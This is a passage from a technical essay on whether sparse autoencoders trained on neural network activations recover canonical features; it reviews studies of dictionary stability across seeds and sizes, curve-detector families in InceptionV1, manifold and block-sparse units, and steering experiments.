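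Real families may span more dimensions, which makes the rule stricter. In the narrower version of the ten-neuron example, where each neuron responds at half strength to its neighbours' preferred orientations, curves 36 degrees apart have a cosine of only 0.67. Five evenly spaced latents could then fail to match, although more closely spaced ones would match.

Low scores are more informative. A latent without a match has no counterpart within 45 degrees, so small shifts in angle can't explain the unshared latents that Paulo and Belrose found, except where the encoder directions caused the mismatch. By the same calculation, if every SAE in the synthetic experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues had covered the plane evenly with four or more latents lying in it, all of those latents would have reappeared. The low rate of reappearance suggests that the latents pointed partly out of the plane or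 left wide gaps in it.

Lim and colleagues found that latents in crowded regions were more stable. They had expected the opposite, because an SAE has more freedom to rotate its directions there. They measured crowding by averaging each latent's cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Of the six properties they tested, crowding was the best single predictor of stability. It ranked a randomly chosen stable latent above an unstable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% for how often a latent is active. The same issue affects this result, because a latent in a crowded region could pass the threshold by matching any of several nearby directions.

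To check for this, Lim and colleagues compared activations on the same text. Stable latents and their best matches had a median correlation of 0.90, which rose to 0.95 for the most crowded tenth of latents. The median correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03.

Suppose each point on the circle activates its two nearest latents, so that a latent's activation falls steadily from its peak to zero over the distance to its neighbour. Suppose also that the whole family is active on only a small share of inputs. If two SAEs tile the circle this way from random starting angles, the median correlation between nearest counterparts is about 0.92, so a correlation of 0.90 doesn't rule out different tilings. But the median correlation with the second-nearest counterpart would be about 0.47, far above what Lim and colleagues observed.

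So the typical stable latent in their SAEs is unlikely to belong to a shifted tiling. A minority of latents could still belong to one without showing up in the median, and curve detectors would be a minority in most dictionaries. Lim and colleagues also note that activating on the same text doesn't prove that two latents play the same causal role.

### Making dictionaries more consistent

Some researchers regard instability as a problem to solve rather than a reason to give up on finding a common set of features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that consistency between runs should be a standard requirement for SAEs. Without it, other researchers can't reproduce a finding about a particular latent, and they have to interpret every new dictionary from scratch. They measure consistency by the average absolute cosine under the best one-to-one pairing $\pi$. For two dictionaries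 of $m$ unit-length directions,

$$\text{PW-MCC}(D,D')=\frac1m\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big|\langle d_i,\,d'_{\pi(i)}\rangle\big| .$$

TopK SAEs reached a score of about 0.80 on language-model activations. Song and colleagues also found that explanations of the paired latents tended to be more alike when the score was high. But a score of 0.80 could come from pairs that all have a cosine of 0.80, so it does not mean that 80% of the latents are shared.

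Their theoretical argument relies on the spark condition. Suppose the true codes have at most $k$ active latents, the reconstruction is exact, and both dictionaries satisfy the condition. Then a suitable dataset determines the dictionary up to order and scale. The theorem they cite guarantees this for a particular set of $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ codes, where $m$ is the number of latents. For an SAE with 16,384 latents and 64 active, that is more than $10^{360}$ codes, so the theorem can't explain scores on real data. A finely tiled circle also violates the spark condition when more than one latent may be active.

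Consistency is possible with much less data than the theorem requires. In a synthetic test with 16 features in eight dimensions and three features active at a time, the theorem would require a set of 940,800 codes. Song and colleagues used 50,000 data points, and TopK SAEs matched the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. They gave the TopK SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active features, which researchers don't know for a real network.

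The ranking was reversed on real activations. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs with an L1 penalty than between TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same, and the table shows some of their results for GPT-2, all from SAEs with 16,384 latents.

| Type of SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
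| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

This may be because the L1 penalty can favor one code over another with the same number of active latents, whereas TopK treats them as equally sparse. The L1 SAE is more stable but explains less of the variance. However, JumpReLU is nearly as accurate as TopK and has about a third as many unstable latents.

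Gerasimov and colleagues also built a dictionary from the latents that reappeared most often across many SAEs. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. Some of its latents became less reproducible during this training, so the usual objective does not always lead to the most stable directions.

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tested the stability of SAEs on vision models, including DINOv2, a supervised vision transformer and two convolutional networks. They retrained each SAE with four random seeds and measured stability with essentially the same average cosine as Song and colleagues. On DINOv2, TopK SAEs with 2,000 latents scored only 0.542, while SAEs with an L1 penalty scored 0.710. Changing 5% or 10% of the training data had a similar effect to changing the seed.

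Fel and colleagues take the TopK score to mean, roughly, that half of the concepts survive retraining and the rest are new. As with Song and colleagues' score, an average can't establish that. The score also depends heavily on the SAEs' setup, since the ordinary TopK SAEs that Nelson and colleagues used as a baseline for their identifiable SAE averaged 0.836 on the same vision model.

To make the dictionary more stable, Fel and colleagues tied its directions to the data. They used K-means, an algorithm that sorts points into clusters, to summarise the activation vectors as 32,000 cluster centres. Each direction then had to be a weighted average of these centres, apart from a small correction. In matrix form,

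$$D=WC+\Lambda,$$

where the rows of $C$ are the fixed centres, each row of $W$ contains non-negative weights that add up to one, and $\Lambda$ is the correction. Training adjusts only $W$, $\Lambda$ and the encoder. On DINOv2 this raised stability from 0.542 to 0.927, with almost no loss of accuracy. The variance explained was 89.3%, compared with 89.5% for TopK.

Part of the gain may come from the shared starting point. The published pseudocode initially sets each direction equal to one of the centres, so runs with the same centres begin with the same dictionary. The directions are also more alike than in an ordinary SAE. The stable rank of the dictionary fell from 141.6 to 5.9. By the usual definition, this means that a single direction accounts for about 17% of the dictionary's total squared length instead of less than 1%. This similarity raises the cosine between unrelated latents, but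 not by enough to explain a score of 0.927.

If all orientations on the circle were equally common, the positions of the K-means centres around it would be arbitrary. Once the researcher had fixed them, however, every SAE could reproduce the same tiling. The tiling would be stable because the centres were fixed, not because those orientations were special in the network.

Other tests suggest that anchored directions capture some real structure. Fel and colleagues made images that each contained four objects, and trained SAEs with exactly as many latents as there were kinds of object. They then measured how accurately the best single latent detected each kind. On DINOv2, the anchored SAE averaged 94%, compared with 81% for TopK. This supports the method for separating objects, but the test did not measure whether it finds the right orientations within a family.

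### Larger and smaller dictionaries

Changing the size of an SAE tests whether its dictionary is complete and whether its latents are atomic. Leask and colleagues did this with eight SAEs for GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2. They developed SAE stitching, which moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures how the reconstruction changes.

If $A$ is the set of latents kept from the smaller SAE and $B$ the set inserted from the larger one, the combined reconstruction is

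$$\hat h=b+\sum_{i\in A}z_i\,d_i+\sum_{j\in B}z'_j\,d'_j .$$

Here $b$ is an average of the two SAEs' constants, weighted by the number of latents from each. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each latent in the larger SAE, find the highest cosine with any latent in the smaller one.
2. If this is below a threshold, call the latent novel and add it to the smaller SAE.
3. Call the remaining latents reconstruction latents, and link each of them to every latent in the smaller SAE whose cosine with it is above the threshold.
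4. Take each connected group of links, remove its latents from the smaller SAE, and insert the corresponding latents from the larger one.

The last step avoids representing the same information twice. Leask and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2 because adding a latent below it tended to reduce the error, while adding one above it tended to increase the error. They used 0.4 for Gemma 2.

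Adding novel latents improved the reconstruction on average, so the smaller SAEs had missed some information altogether. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the 768-latent SAE. One of these 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59, about twice as much as the larger SAE's.

Swapping the connected groups also reduced the error on average, and it reduced the number of active latents. By repeating both steps, the researchers could move gradually from the SAE with 768 latents to one with 12,288.

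Stitching would classify many extra rotated copies as reconstruction latents, meaning that the smaller SAE already captures their information. If the smaller SAE covered a circle in a plane with four evenly spaced latents, any new latent in that plane would be within 45 degrees of an existing one and would count as a reconstruction latent. A latent that filled a wider gap could count as novel. This is a reasonable way to distinguish finer tiling from missing parts of a family, although the result depends on the similarity threshold.

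Some latents in the larger SAEs were finer versions of latents in the smaller SAE, but others were similar to several of the smaller SAE's latents at once, which suggests that they combined them. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and activate two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine latents, one for each combination, and activate only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine latents, even though they contain no new information. A larger dictionary can therefore be more complete but less atomic.

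To test for combinations directly, the researchers trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. They rebuilt each of the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 SAE as a sum of about four directions, called meta-latents, from a list of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

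Leask and colleagues tested whether these breakdowns made sense by giving a language model descriptions of the meta-latents that made up a latent and having it choose the latent's own description from five options. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size. When the researchers replaced the meta-latents with the closest of those latents and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse.

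But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the breakdowns missed much of what distinguishes the original latents. A breakdown also doesn't prove that its parts are more fundamental than the whole. As with the two lists for the layer of line detectors, the directions in each set may be mixtures of those in the other. For a family of curve latents, a meta-SAE might show that the directions share a small subspace without identifying which orientations are the basic ones.

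Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is likely to provide canonical units for every purpose, and they recommend trying several sizes for each task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist at all. Their experiments rule out finding such units simply by training larger SAEs of the kind they tested, but another method might still succeed.

Fel and colleagues calculated the cosine between each direction that a vision classifier's final layer uses to recognise a class and the closest latent in the dictionary. For a TopK SAE on the convolutional network ConvNeXt, the average was about 0.17 with both 512 and 32,000 latents. For the supervised vision transformer, it rose from 0.13 to 0.29. Adding latents therefore brought the dictionary only slightly closer, or no closer, to directions that the network uses. However, these directions represent whole classes, and a dictionary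 could represent a class with several latents.

### Retraining the network

All the experiments so far kept the network fixed and changed the SAE. They show whether the method describes one set of weights consistently, not whether two separately trained networks learn the same features. Even if a network has a definite set of features, an unreliable SAE could fail to find it, and a reliable SAE could still find different features in two networks.

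Two networks have different activation spaces, so the cosine between a direction in one and a direction in the other is meaningless. Researchers instead compare the networks by showing both the same images and correlating the activations of their neurons or latents.

In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) argue that correlations between neurons can make two networks look less alike than they are, because the networks might represent the same features but distribute them differently among their neurons. If a neuron in one network responds to a single feature and its best match in the other mixes that feature equally with $n-1$ others, their correlation is only $1/\sqrt n$ when the features are uncorrelated, or 0.58 for $n=3$.

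They trained pairs of ResNet-50 networks and pairs of vision transformers on ImageNet from different random seeds, then trained a TopK SAE for each network. They compared neurons with neurons and latents with latents, using an average correlation that allows one unit to have several partial matches. In the vision transformers, latents agreed more than neurons at both depths they tested, and the difference was larger in the deeper layer. In ResNet-50, latents agreed more than neurons in the deep layer but less in the intermediate one.

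The gains suggest that some features recur across networks even when their neurons don't match well. This fits with Zhou and Klindt's finding that more interpretable neurons tend to have counterparts in other vision models. But Longon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't verify how real networks arrange their features, and that the SAEs may construct new representations instead of separating existing ones. They also used linear regression to predict one network's activations from the other's. Predicting neurons from latents generally worked better than predicting neurons from neurons, but predicting latents from latents worked worse. They suspect this is because the errors of the two SAEs add up.

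Longon and colleagues suggest that the intermediate layer of ResNet-50 has simpler features that its neurons already separate fairly well, and that the SAE therefore adds more errors than it removes. Rotated copies are also most common in the earlier layers of convolutional networks, but the study did not test for them. Two networks could each have a complete family of curve detectors, with one family's preferred orientations halfway between the other's. Their individual detectors would correlate imperfectly even though both networks represented every orientation. Researchers would have to rotate the images and compare the two sets of responses as a whole to find out whether the family recurs.

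## Families, subspaces and manifolds as the unit instead of directions

SAEs trained with different random seeds or dictionary sizes share some latents but not others, and researchers interpret this differently. Some expect better methods to find one canonical list of directions. Others think there is a canonical list of larger units, such as families, subspaces or manifolds. Leask and colleagues doubt that one list can suit every purpose. The network's own computation might also determine which list, if any, is canonical, through the way its weights and nonlinearities treat the activations. InceptionV1's curve detectors are a useful test of all four positions because they are among the most closely studied features.

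### A unique list of directions

The strongest recent case for a canonical list of directions comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model represents every input $x$ exactly as

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i,$$

where the activations $z_i(x)$ are non-negative and at most $K$ of them differ from zero. The directions must also satisfy one half of the restricted isometry property, which means that no combination of up to $2K$ directions can come close to cancelling out. Finally, there must be inputs that combine every possible set of $K$ features at sufficiently varied strengths.

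Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary can describe all the inputs exactly with a smaller limit on active features. A dictionary with fewer directions would need at least $2K$ active features on some input. Earlier uniqueness theorems compared only dictionaries of the same size and sparsity, so this result rules out many more alternatives.

A second theorem predicts that an SAE too small to hold every feature will learn the most common ones, as long as its sparsity is appropriate. Larger SAEs should then keep those features and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn each text into a single vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents, about 70% of them had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their latents, whereas the overlap for principal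 component analysis was usually zero and never above 15%. In some cases a general feature faded as the SAE grew and then returned in still larger SAEs, as the theory predicts.

These results are evidence that larger SAEs don't just split every feature into finer ones. But a tiled manifold could also produce matches that persist, because latents spaced evenly around a circle have close counterparts in any finer tiling, whatever angle each SAE's tiling starts from.

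The theorem's assumptions are also hard to satisfy for rotated copies. In the simplified layer of ten curve neurons, the activation vectors for the ten preferred orientations span seven dimensions. Any eight of these vectors are therefore linearly dependent, which the isometry condition forbids once $K$ is at least 4, so a canonical list could include at most seven directions from this space. If orientation were also exactly continuous and symmetric, the symmetry argument against a unique dictionary would apply, and at least one of the theorem's assumptions would fail.

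### Sums of manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues start from a model of representation in which the basic unit can be curved. Each active feature contributes one point from its own manifold, and the activation vector is the sum of these points:

$$h=\sum_{i\in S} m_i,\qquad m_i\in\mathcal M_i .$$

Here $S$ is the small set of active features. If every manifold is a straight ray, the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. For curve detectors, $\mathcal M_i$ would be the whole loop of orientations, and the position of $m_i$ on the loop would give the curve's orientation, so the family counts as one feature. The researchers treat this model as a working assumption and don't claim that real networks satisfy it exactly.

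They define subspace capture as the ideal way for an SAE to represent a manifold. Suppose the manifold spans $k$ dimensions. The SAE captures it if one fixed group of at most $k$ latents can reconstruct every point on it to within a small error. Their theorem guarantees capture if $k$ of the SAE's directions span the right subspace, the reconstruction error is low, and the dictionary's coherence satisfies

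$$\mu<\frac{1}{2k-1}.$$

This restates the coherence bound for unique codes. For the earlier example of 4,096 random directions, it covers only manifolds that span three dimensions or fewer. A curve loop that spans seven dimensions would need a coherence below 0.077. The theorem also assumes an idealised sparse code, which a trained encoder may not find.

Ordinary SAEs have another difficulty with circles, because their activations can't be negative. Two latents can represent only points in the wedge between their directions. A full circle around the origin spans two dimensions but needs at least three latents, so an ordinary SAE can't capture it in the strict sense.

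An SAE that doesn't capture a manifold has to tile it. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of tiling. In shattering, almost completely different sets of latents are active on different parts of the manifold. In dilution, the sets overlap considerably, but no group of $k$ or fewer latents accounts for the whole manifold. InceptionV1's curve neurons fall between the two, since neighbouring neurons respond to many of the same curves but neurons for opposite orientations share almost none.

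To see when each outcome occurs, the researchers generated data from 48 known manifolds in 128 dimensions, with six versions each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, doughnut-shaped surfaces and spirals. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and varied how many could be active at once. The SAEs captured the manifolds best with about four active latents, shattered them with fewer, and diluted them with many more. So the same data can produce any of the three outcomes, depending on a setting the researcher chooses.

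This test may be easier than a real network. With the usual embeddings, such as two dimensions for a circle and three for a sphere, the 48 manifolds need only 120 dimensions in total, while superposition, as the researchers define it, requires more than 128.

### Grouping latents by when they are active

If an SAE has spread a manifold over many latents, a researcher can try to regroup them afterwards. Bhalla and colleagues do this with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. They set $s_i=1$ if latent $i$ is active and $s_i=-1$ if it isn't, and fit the distribution

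$$p(s)\propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i b_is_i\Big).$$

The number $b_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly latents $i$ and $j$ depend on each other once the model accounts for the other latents. Captured manifolds should produce positive couplings, because their latents are active together. Shattered manifolds should produce negative couplings, because their latents exclude each other, and diluted manifolds should produce a mixture. A strong coupling, whether positive or negative, therefore suggests that two latents belong to the same manifold.

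This would suit curve detectors, since two detectors for opposite orientations belong to the same family although they are almost never active together. But unrelated features can also strongly exclude each other, such as detectors for objects that appear in different kinds of scene. Researchers can use the couplings to find possible groups, but they still have to check what each group represents.

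On the synthetic data, the couplings recovered the true groups. Bhalla and colleagues then applied the method to an SAE for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. It found groups for temperature, colours, political bias and, unexpectedly, uncertainty and measurement error in scientific texts. SAEs for this layer mostly diluted the manifolds. The researchers regard regrouping as an unreliable workaround, because latents with mixed responses blur the pattern of couplings. Most of this research took place at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In its summary for a general audience, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, the company likewise expects methods designed for manifolds to be more efficient.

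### Circles and counting curves in language models

Some of the clearest examples of multidimensional features come from language models. In 2024, Engels and colleagues reported that the days of the week form a circle in activation space. Dalili and Mahdavi show similar rings for days and months in layer 8 of Mistral-7B, an open language model. When they moved an activation vector around a ring, the model's predictions for the next day or month changed, so the ring affects the output.

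The subspace-aware SAE replaces single directions with groups of directions and limits how many groups can be active. A penalty encourages each group to use few dimensions. In Mistral-7B, one group contained the complete ring of months in calendar order. The method provably recovers the right subspace with a single group, but only in an idealised model with one feature. The proof doesn't cover how to divide a sum of several features.

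Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, places line breaks in text of a fixed width. To do this, the model must track how many characters are already on the line. The researchers averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting, open curve. Six dimensions contain 95% of the variation along it.

Ten latents cover the same curve, and about two are active for most counts. Their reconstruction follows the curve closely but kinks slightly near the latents' directions. Gurnee and colleagues write that such features tile the manifolds "in a canonical way". The main evidence for this is that the features recur in dictionaries of different sizes, although the larger dictionaries split some of them by line width.

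Recurrence is evidence that something in the data fixes the positions of the latents, but it doesn't prove that no other tiling would work as well. Fixed positions are more plausible for character counts than for curve detectors. The character count begins at the start of a line, and the latents respond to wider ranges as the count increases, so shifting every latent by the same number of characters would give a worse fit in some places. Curve orientations form a loop with no starting point, and the loop's symmetry may leave nothing to fix the positions.

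### Dictionaries made of blocks

*Structuring Sparsity* tested larger units directly on vision models, using what it calls block-sparse featurizers. They divide the dictionary into blocks of $b$ directions each. If $z_g$ is the list of $b$ activations in block $g$ and the columns of $D_g$ are its directions, the reconstruction is

$$\hat h=\sum_{g\in S}D_g z_g .$$

In two of the three versions, the featurizer keeps the blocks with the largest lengths $\lVert z_g\rVert_2$ and sets the rest to zero. The third version shrinks every block's length and removes the blocks that reach zero. Activations within a block can be positive or negative, so a block of two directions can cover an entire circle. The length of $z_g$ indicates how strongly the feature is present, and its direction indicates which variant is present.

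The researchers first tried to recover 128 known features, half of them curved, from data in 128 dimensions. By the embeddings they list, the features' dimensions add up to about 237, so the features overlapped heavily. The best-matching block explained 93% to 97% of the variance in each feature on average, compared with 53% for an ordinary TopK SAE using as many latents as the feature has dimensions. Two rival methods with larger units, SMixAE and MFA, reached 71% and 38%. MFA assumes that each activation vector comes from one region rather than a sum of several. Changing both methods to select and add blocks raised these figures to 85% and 88%. The data followed the assumptions of block-sparse featurizers, so these results show only that the method works when those assumptions are true.

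The test on InceptionV1 is more relevant to rotated copies. The researchers gave each block 16 dimensions and found one block that was active for drawn curves at every orientation. They rotated a curve through a full turn and split the block's contribution into harmonics, where harmonic $\omega$ completes $\omega$ cycles per turn. The first three harmonics accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation. To check that the higher harmonics weren't noise, they passed an artificial signal containing only the first harmonic and random noise through the same block. The second and third harmonics then fell to 0.04% each.

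In an accompanying article, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun describe the harmonics as symmetries that the network has learned. A simpler explanation is that the detectors have narrow tuning curves, since any family of such detectors produces higher harmonics. In the narrower version of the ten-neuron example, the first three harmonics make up about 60%, 31% and 9% of the variation. The noise test rules out random fluctuations as the cause, but not narrow tuning.

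Finding the whole family in one block also does not show that the network represents it as one feature. A sixteen-dimensional block can hold ten separate directions. Because neighbouring curve detectors respond together and the method counts active blocks, placing them in the same block lowers the count even if they are separate features. The result does show that one block can replace many latents and still preserve information about orientation.

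On DINOv3, a newer self-supervised vision transformer, the researchers compared dictionaries by how many bits they needed to describe an activation vector to a given accuracy. Blocks of two to four dimensions generally gave the shortest descriptions. But in one of the three versions, the best size varied between one and three dimensions, and a one-dimensional block is an ordinary direction. The best size also fell as the dictionary grew. The researchers trust the general advantage of blocks more than any particular size.

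They also concluded that visual concepts typically have two to four dimensions, even when blocks have room for 16. This figure is the stable rank, the total variance divided by the largest variance along any one direction. The effective rank gives more weight to directions with little variance, and by that measure two of the three versions used about ten of the 16 dimensions. The curve block's stable rank is also lower than the number of dimensions it needs. It is about 3.4 if the first harmonic splits evenly between the two directions of its plane, but covering the first three harmonics takes six dimensions.

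### Dividing larger units

Uniqueness is still a problem with units larger than directions, because the directions inside a block are arbitrary. Rotating them and adjusting the activations to match changes neither the reconstruction nor the block's length. *Structuring Sparsity* accepts this and treats the subspace as the unit. Researchers can choose axes afterwards with principal component analysis, but in a perfectly symmetric plane of orientations, all axes have equal variance, so the choice is still arbitrary.

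This freedom is fairly harmless, since it is like choosing which orientation to call zero degrees. A more serious problem is that the boundaries between blocks can also be ambiguous. Suppose an activation vector is the sum of $u$ from a subspace $U$ and $v$ from a subspace $V$. For any linear map $T$ from $V$ to $U$,

$$u+v=(u-Tv)+(v+Tv).$$

The first bracket still lies in $U$, while the second lies in a tilted version of $V$. If the two features always occur together, both divisions use two blocks and reconstruct the data equally well. Zhao's point that reconstruction alone can't reliably separate features that always occur together therefore extends to subspaces.

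Inputs in which the features occur separately can remove the ambiguity. If $v$ sometimes appears alone, the original division represents it with one block and the tilted division needs two, so block sparsity favours the original. But curve harmonics never occur separately, because every drawn curve produces all of them at once. We can describe the same loop as one curve in six dimensions or as three circles in three planes, and the activations alone give no reason to prefer either.

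Similarly, properties that vary independently could count as one feature or several. Bhalla and colleagues found that Llama represents years along a helix, which we can describe as one curve or as the sum of a circle and a straight line. Most of their SAEs had separate latents for final digits and decades, which roughly matches the second description. Both descriptions can reconstruct the activations exactly, so we can't use reconstruction accuracy to decide whether the years are one feature or two.

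In other cases, the activations do provide an answer. Suppose a family varies in two properties, $\theta$ and $\phi$. If its representation is the sum of one curve for each property, $a(\theta)+b(\phi)$, then

$$f(\theta_1,\phi_1)+f(\theta_2,\phi_2)=f(\theta_1,\phi_2)+f(\theta_2,\phi_1)$$

for all values. If this equation fails, the family needs a surface that isn't a sum of two curves.

InceptionV1's colour-contrast family can't satisfy the equation if it represents its own symmetry exactly. Let $\theta$ be orientation and $\phi$ be hue. A half turn in both leaves the pattern unchanged, so

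$$a(\theta+180^\circ)-a(\theta)=b(\phi)-b(\phi+180^\circ).$$

The left side doesn't depend on hue and the right side doesn't depend on orientation, so both must equal a constant. That constant is zero because two half turns restore the original orientation. A half turn in orientation alone would then leave the activations unchanged, and the layer couldn't distinguish green on the left from green on the right. The colour-contrast neurons do distinguish them, so one surface is the better description here.

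### What steering can show

Researchers also defend larger units with steering experiments, in which they change a network's activations and observe the output. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a small model that predicts the next image of a car in a valley. The activation vectors for different car positions form a curved string. When the researchers moved the activation vector along a curve fitted to this string, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly over the hills. When they moved it in a straight line between the vectors for two positions, the image became garbled, and the car sometimes jumped to an unrelated position.

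Bhalla and colleagues also followed a curved path, approximated by short straight lines, when they steered Llama between neighbouring values, and the predictions changed smoothly. In SDXL, an image-generating model, *Structuring Sparsity* moved the activations within a single block and produced many variations of pretzels, hats and cups of coffee. The axes of the image grids had no clear meaning, although neighbouring images were alike.

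These experiments show that curved paths affect the output and that a single direction often describes them poorly. They don't show that a manifold is the only correct unit, because if separate latents tile a curve, lowering one while raising its neighbour follows nearly the same path. Steering could still help researchers choose between two ways of dividing a manifold. If the manifold represents years, for example, a researcher could replace only the part of the activation vector that represents the decade. If the model then behaved as if 1987 had become 1957, the decade and the final digit would be separate parts in its computation.

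### Different units for different purposes

The character-counting study provides the best support for choosing units by purpose. Gurnee and colleagues describe the same representation in four ways, none of which was best for every task. Ten latents helped them discover the mechanism, a six-dimensional subspace helped them intervene, a curve helped them understand how the model builds and compares counts, and a set of 150 classifiers, one for each count, helped them analyse individual components.

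The required accuracy also depends on the task. When *Structuring Sparsity* degraded DINOv3's activations, image classification was almost unaffected with 20% of the variance missing, but depth estimation could tolerate a loss of only about 10%. A dictionary that is accurate enough for classification may therefore be inadequate for depth estimation.

Some descriptions are still better than others. The descriptions of the character count constrain one another, since the latents lie near the curve and the curve lies in the subspace. A list of curve latents that couldn't reconstruct the loop of orientations would be wrong for any purpose that depends on orientation. The evidence favors the view that one structure has several compatible descriptions over the view that there is no structure.

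### Units that the network's computation favours

Even if several descriptions fit the activations, the network might use only one of them when it computes. In the character-counting model, the computation supports describing the counts as a curve. To detect the end of a line, the model compares the current count with the line width. It does this with attention heads, which compare information at different positions in a text. The weights of some heads rotate one counting curve so that it lines up with the other at a particular offset. Several heads with different offsets together estimate how many characters remain.

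Interventions support this account. Removing the subspace that contains the curve made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly affected its predictions of other tokens. Replacing the activations for one count with those for another, in only six dimensions, changed where the model broke the line.

For InceptionV1's curve detectors, the natural unit depends on the part of the computation. Filters connect one evenly spaced family of curve detectors to another. If the weights at the centre of these filters are perfectly equivariant, they depend only on the difference in orientation between the two neurons they connect. Such weights can rescale a harmonic or rotate it within its own plane, but they can't mix it with another harmonic. Harmonics are therefore the natural unit for this part of the computation, and no neuron's orientation has a special role.

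ReLU instead makes the neurons the natural units, because it acts on each neuron separately. It also mixes the harmonics. In the simplified layer of ten neurons, responses of $\cos(\theta-\theta_i)$ would span only two dimensions without ReLU. Setting the negative values to zero adds a constant and higher harmonics, raising the total to seven. A canonical unit based on the whole computation would have to account for both the weights and the nonlinearity.

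Later layers can use the same family in different ways. One neuron may require a curve at a particular orientation, while another adds up the responses to many orientations. Causal experiments could show which information each neuron uses, but the evidence for a single curve block in *Structuring Sparsity* comes from activations rather than interventions. A direct test would replace the block's contribution for a curve at one orientation with its contribution for another. If the next layer then responded as it does to an actual rotated curve, the block would contain the orientation information that layer uses. Repeating the test with only some of the harmonics or neurons would show whether the next layer depends on the whole loop or on smaller parts of it.
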